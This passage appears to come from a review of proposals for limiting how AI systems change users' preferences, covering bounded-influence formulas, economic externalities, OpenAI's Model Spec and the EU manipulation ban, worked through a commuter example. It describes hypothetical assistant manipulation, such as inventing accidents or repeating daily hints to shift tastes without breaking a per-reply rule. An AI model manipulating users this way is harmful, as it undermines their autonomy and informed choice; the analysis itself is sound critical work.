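Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take it for granted that AI systems will change people and try to specify which changes are acceptable. They build on the model by Carroll and colleagues, but they separate a person's beliefs (bₜ) from her preferences (θₜ), and divide the preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. At each step, the system's action aₜ and the design of the interaction mₜ, such as how a screen presents the options, can affect her preferences, her beliefs and the state of the world xₜ:

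(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The system then pursues its best estimate of her well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these, bounded influence, compares the preferences she can be expected to have under the system's policy π with those she would have under a baseline policy π₀. With d as a measure of distance, the gap at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

A policy is acceptable only if it keeps within a cap at every step and a total budget B over the whole period:

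Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

For the employee, we can measure distance by adding up the differences in her two ratings. The table shows this distance at the end of the year.

| Her ratings under the baseline | Assistant leads her to the bus | To the bicycle | Assistant tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5, as at the start | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 and 3, as a bus rider | 0 | 10 | 5 |
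| 4 and 8, as a cyclist | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If her tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, the two commutes are equally far from that baseline, so a cap on the final gap allows both or neither. If she would have become a bus rider anyway because her colleagues take the bus, leading her to the bus creates no gap, while leading her to the bicycle creates a gap of 10. Whoever chooses the baseline may therefore decide where the assistant can lead her. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on culture and stage of life, and they leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open.

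The last column shows a flaw in the formula. An assistant that tosses a coin changes her ratings by 5 points whichever way the coin lands. But the formula compares average preferences, and her ratings average 6.5 and 5.5 across the two outcomes, only 1 point from where she started. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this by comparing the probabilities of all the paths a person might take.

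The cap limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline at any time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. With a cap of 2 and a fixed baseline, the assistant could move her preferences by 2 points in one month, but it couldn't move them by half a point a month for five months. To limit speed, the cap would have to compare her preferences each month with those of the month before.

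How much of the total budget a change uses depends on how long it lasts. Counting monthly, a gap of 5 points uses 60 points of the budget in a year, and a gap of half a point uses the same amount in ten years. Even a small permanent change will eventually exceed any fixed budget. This makes sense for an addiction, but much less for an education, which people hope will have lasting effects.

### Approval at the end

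A second constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when she looks back:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ (tau) is everything that happened, θ_T is her preferences at the end, and ε (epsilon) is how much dissatisfaction the rule allows. D is high if she would now prefer some readily available alternative.

The rule catches cases such as Derek, who became a poet and hated it. It can't be used to choose between the bus and the bicycle, because the assistant will have helped form the preferences by which the employee judges it, and her dissatisfaction will be zero either way. Kanwal and Tran mention checking for endorsement over a longer period instead, but this would help only if some of the checks came before her tastes changed.

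The remaining constraints rule out particular kinds of harm. The assistant must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, so it can't put her off cycling by making up accidents. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It must also limit conflict between the layers of her preferences. If she thinks of herself as a cyclist but enjoys the bus more, the assistant can end the conflict either by helping her enjoy cycling or by making her stop caring about being a cyclist.

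If both commutes satisfy all the constraints, the choice depends on the system's estimate of her well-being. The system has to base that estimate on her behavior, feedback and words, all of which it may already have influenced.

### Harm outside the price system

Economists have also started to treat influence on preferences as a harm that market prices don't reflect. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, starts from a classic theorem in welfare economics that, under certain conditions, a government can achieve any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade. Perrier lists seven conditions for this to hold in an economy with AI systems more capable than the institutions that govern them. One is that nobody manipulates other people's preferences between the redistribution and the trading.

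Suppose the government has set up its transfers so that the employee will buy a bus pass. Before she does, an AI system makes her prefer cycling, and she buys a bicycle for the same price. The market no longer produces the planned outcome, which the government had judged efficient by her old tastes. Perrier calls this a manipulation externality. Prices also leave out the harm from pollution, but pollution doesn't change the preferences economists use to measure that harm.

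Perrier doesn't count changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information. He also excludes a change if someone has priced it, compensated her for it or covered it with suitable rights, or if the planned purchase is still the best one she can afford. Under this last exception, the assistant's leading her to the bus doesn't count, because she already preferred the bus and strengthening her taste for it doesn't affect what she buys. The exception is reasonable for judging whether a market will deliver a planned outcome, but it makes the definition miss most preference lock-in.

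The harm would also be hard to price, because she might demand a large sum to become a cyclist before the change but pay to stay one afterward. The duck hunters' valuations of their marsh similarly depended on the legal starting point, and Perrier offers no method for choosing between such figures.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that satisfying a want that a system has induced does not prove that the person benefits. Ruan instead considers whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices.

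This standard gives some reason to prefer the bicycle. A cyclist can switch to the bus any morning, whereas someone who has spent years on the bus may no longer be fit or confident enough to cycle. But it is hard to measure whether someone can still revise her aims. A cyclist who never considers the bus may have lost that ability, or may be happy cycling. Ruan leaves formulas and measurement for later work.

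Edelman and colleagues propose an AI intermediary that would represent thousands of customers and pay companies according to how much they improved the customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values. A gym, for example, would no longer profit from members who pay but never come. It could still profit by encouraging values that are easy to satisfy. The contract could prevent this by specifying the customers' values in advance, but that would create a reason to keep those values from changing.

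### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

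Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to changing preferences, which holds that a model should consider how a user might respond to facts she has overlooked or to a chance to think again. If she might regret an angry email, the model can tell her so. But it should not act on its prediction of what she will eventually decide as though she had already decided it.

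Suppose the employee has told her assistant that she wants more exercise, and then asks for the next bus. The assistant may mention the bicycle, but if she still wants the bus, it should tell her when the next one leaves. It may not override her on the grounds that she would love cycling a year from now. This rule is a good safeguard against relying on preferences that the assistant would create. It is less effective against repetition, because an assistant that mentioned cycling every morning might turn her into a cyclist without breaking the rule in any single reply.

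An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes sets of prompts that test how well models follow each principle. These tests can detect a bad reply, but not how replies affect someone over a year. OpenAI has taken part in research that could detect some of these longer-term effects, including the 28-day ChatGPT trial described earlier.

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give models little guidance in hard cases.

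### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act separately bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

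Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Since August 2025, companies that violate them have faced fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). According to the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, and ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

The travel assistant would probably be legal under these rules whichever way of travelling it led the employee to prefer. Scaring her off cycling with invented accidents would be deceptive, but riding the bus is unlikely to do her significant harm. Changing her taste slowly and honestly would not be a banned technique.

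Harmful cases could also be hard to prove. By the time a person's tastes have changed, she may be making informed decisions that fit her new tastes. A regulator would have to show what she would have decided without the system. The ban doesn't require companies to measure how their products change what users want, so the regulator may have little data for estimating this.

### The case for giving people what they want

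Given these difficulties, one could argue for simply helping people get what they want now. This can include changing what they want, because people often want someone to change them. They take courses in wine or opera partly to acquire the taste, and they may ask an assistant to argue against their political views to find out if they are wrong. A system with a strict influence limit would have to stop arguing just as it began to persuade them. With a cap of 4 and her opening ratings as the baseline, the travel assistant could not fully turn the employee into a cyclist even if she had asked it to.

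Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. An AI tutor that inspired as much love of mathematics as a typical human tutor would use none of its budget. But one that inspired much more would soon reach the limit, although this may be why the parents chose it. Kanwal and Tran say they are most concerned about large changes that leave people worse off, but the bounded influence formula treats good and bad changes alike.

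Replacing preferences also gives power to whoever sets the limits, negotiates the norms or decides what counts as flourishing. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI gives a related reason for having its models follow instructions instead of pursuing humanity's benefit on their own: it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

A system can also do a lot of good without changing anyone's tastes. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study people who have a fixed ranking but sometimes misjudge it. In their example, Alice ranks three routes, but one time in ten she mistakes the second-best for the best. If a map program shows her only the best and the worst, she always chooses correctly. Showing her the two best would be less helpful, because those are the ones she confuses.

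Alice is only getting what she always wanted, but an observer might take the change in her choices as a sign of manipulation. Kanwal and Tran's method could avoid this mistake because it compares the choices people would make from the same options. If Alice had all three routes to choose from again, she would choose as she did before using the program.

The case for satisfying a preference is weakest when the system helped to create it. Helping the employee become a cyclist seems fine if she asks in her first week, but a request after a year of daily hints is much weaker evidence that she wanted this for herself. One compromise would limit only the changes people haven't asked for, and rely on requests made before the system has had time to influence them, so that coaches and teachers could still do their work. But companies that profit from changing their customers would want permission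 as early as possible, probably through a box that people tick at sign-up without reading it.
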